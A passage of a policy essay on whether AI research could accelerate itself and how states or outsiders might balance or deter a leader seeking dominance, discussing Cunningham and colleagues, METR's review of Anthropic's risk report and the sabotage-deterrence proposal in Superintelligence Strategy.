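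Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled annually. From this they infer that research effort must triple each time efficiency triples, or progress will slow. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch's index, and better models make researchers more productive.

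If each point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent, seven points nearly triple the effort and the process can sustain itself. The paper's rough estimate is 9 per cent per point, which multiplies effort by only about 1.9, so the rest of the increase has to come from more researchers and chips.

A developer could double its speed and still be below this threshold. Its doubling time would be shorter, but would not keep shrinking unless the number of people and chips also grew faster. Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. They said the return had been rising and might pass the threshold soon. The 9 per cent relies on workers' reports of how much AI helps them, so the margin below 15 is not very reassuring.

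Several shortages could slow the process:

- Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a better idea may not help if they have to wait for a machine.
- Companies may run short of electricity or of investors willing to pay for larger training runs.
- People still choose what to work on. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.
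- AI may become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at running a factory or designing a weapon.

METR saw no sign that shortages of compute, data or ideas would stop progress at Anthropic within a year, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, each improvement has made the next one harder to find. AI may follow the same pattern, but so far researchers have offset it by spending more every year.

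Even a clear winner in AI might not be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that unless the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, the losers could still resist together and might catch up. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spying would soon erase any lead. In that case, a balancer that missed its first chance could still do some good.

The two cases depend on different evidence, and the most important evidence is inside the companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But the public did not learn of METR's view until 5 November, almost four months later, and METR had far better access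 than any foreign government is likely to get.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to tell how fast the work is going. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that a full account could help other developers speed up. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions also keep a would-be balancer from knowing when to act.

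A balancer therefore seems able to wait in the contest among companies, where leads are short and any one mistake matters little. In the contest between states, a government that waits for public proof of a decisive lead will probably be too late if AI research starts to accelerate itself. To act in time, a government would need to have its measures ready and agree in advance on the evidence that would trigger them.

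### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that cannot safely wait might instead threaten to stop any rival that gets too far ahead. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each great power would be ready to use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres to disrupt any project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance. This threat would deter every power from attempting such a project. The paper compares the arrangement to nuclear deterrence.

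Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the race as a game with illustrative scores. If neither country races, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if a believable threat of sabotage reduced the lone racer's score from 4 to 1, neither would want to start. A country that thought its rival was already racing would still join in, unless it trusted the sabotage to work.

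Sabotage also has an advantage over adding weight. A four-month delay removes the leader's four-month lead whether power doubles every year or every two months, while adding enough weight to match the leader gets much harder as the doubling time falls. A saboteur has to find the right target and damage it badly enough, but it does not have to match any share of the leader's power.

Critics doubt that states could detect a bid for AI dominance or stop it. A training run that might lead to dominance looks much like one that produces an ordinary chatbot, and a developer can copy its models and spread its work over several sites. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over activity that seems harmless.

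They concede that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But a threat that depends on this would take effect very late, and fear of it could push the leader to hide its work or strike first. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of such a preventive war.

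An outsider would have all these difficulties and some of its own. It would have to threaten both sides, watch projects in two countries, and survive the response. A company could not do this legally. A chip supplier could refuse new deliveries, but that would take months to slow a developer. A government that hosts data centres could switch off only those on its own soil. The Dutch or South Korean government could probably carry out a cyberattack, but both countries rely on the United States for their defence and could hardly admit to sabotaging an American project. The threat would not deter anyone unless the government admitted at least to having the capability.

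Britain and France are better protected because they have nuclear weapons, and both have capable intelligence services. But Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, so its independence from Washington is doubtful. France built its own missiles. A French president could perhaps tell Washington and Beijing that France would disrupt any attempt to dominate the world with AI, and some officials in those capitals might believe it.

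But France would be threatening a country whose cloud services its own government and companies use, based on information it had to keep secret. If it were wrong about one training run, it would have attacked an ally for nothing, and neither side would have much reason to trust its next warning.
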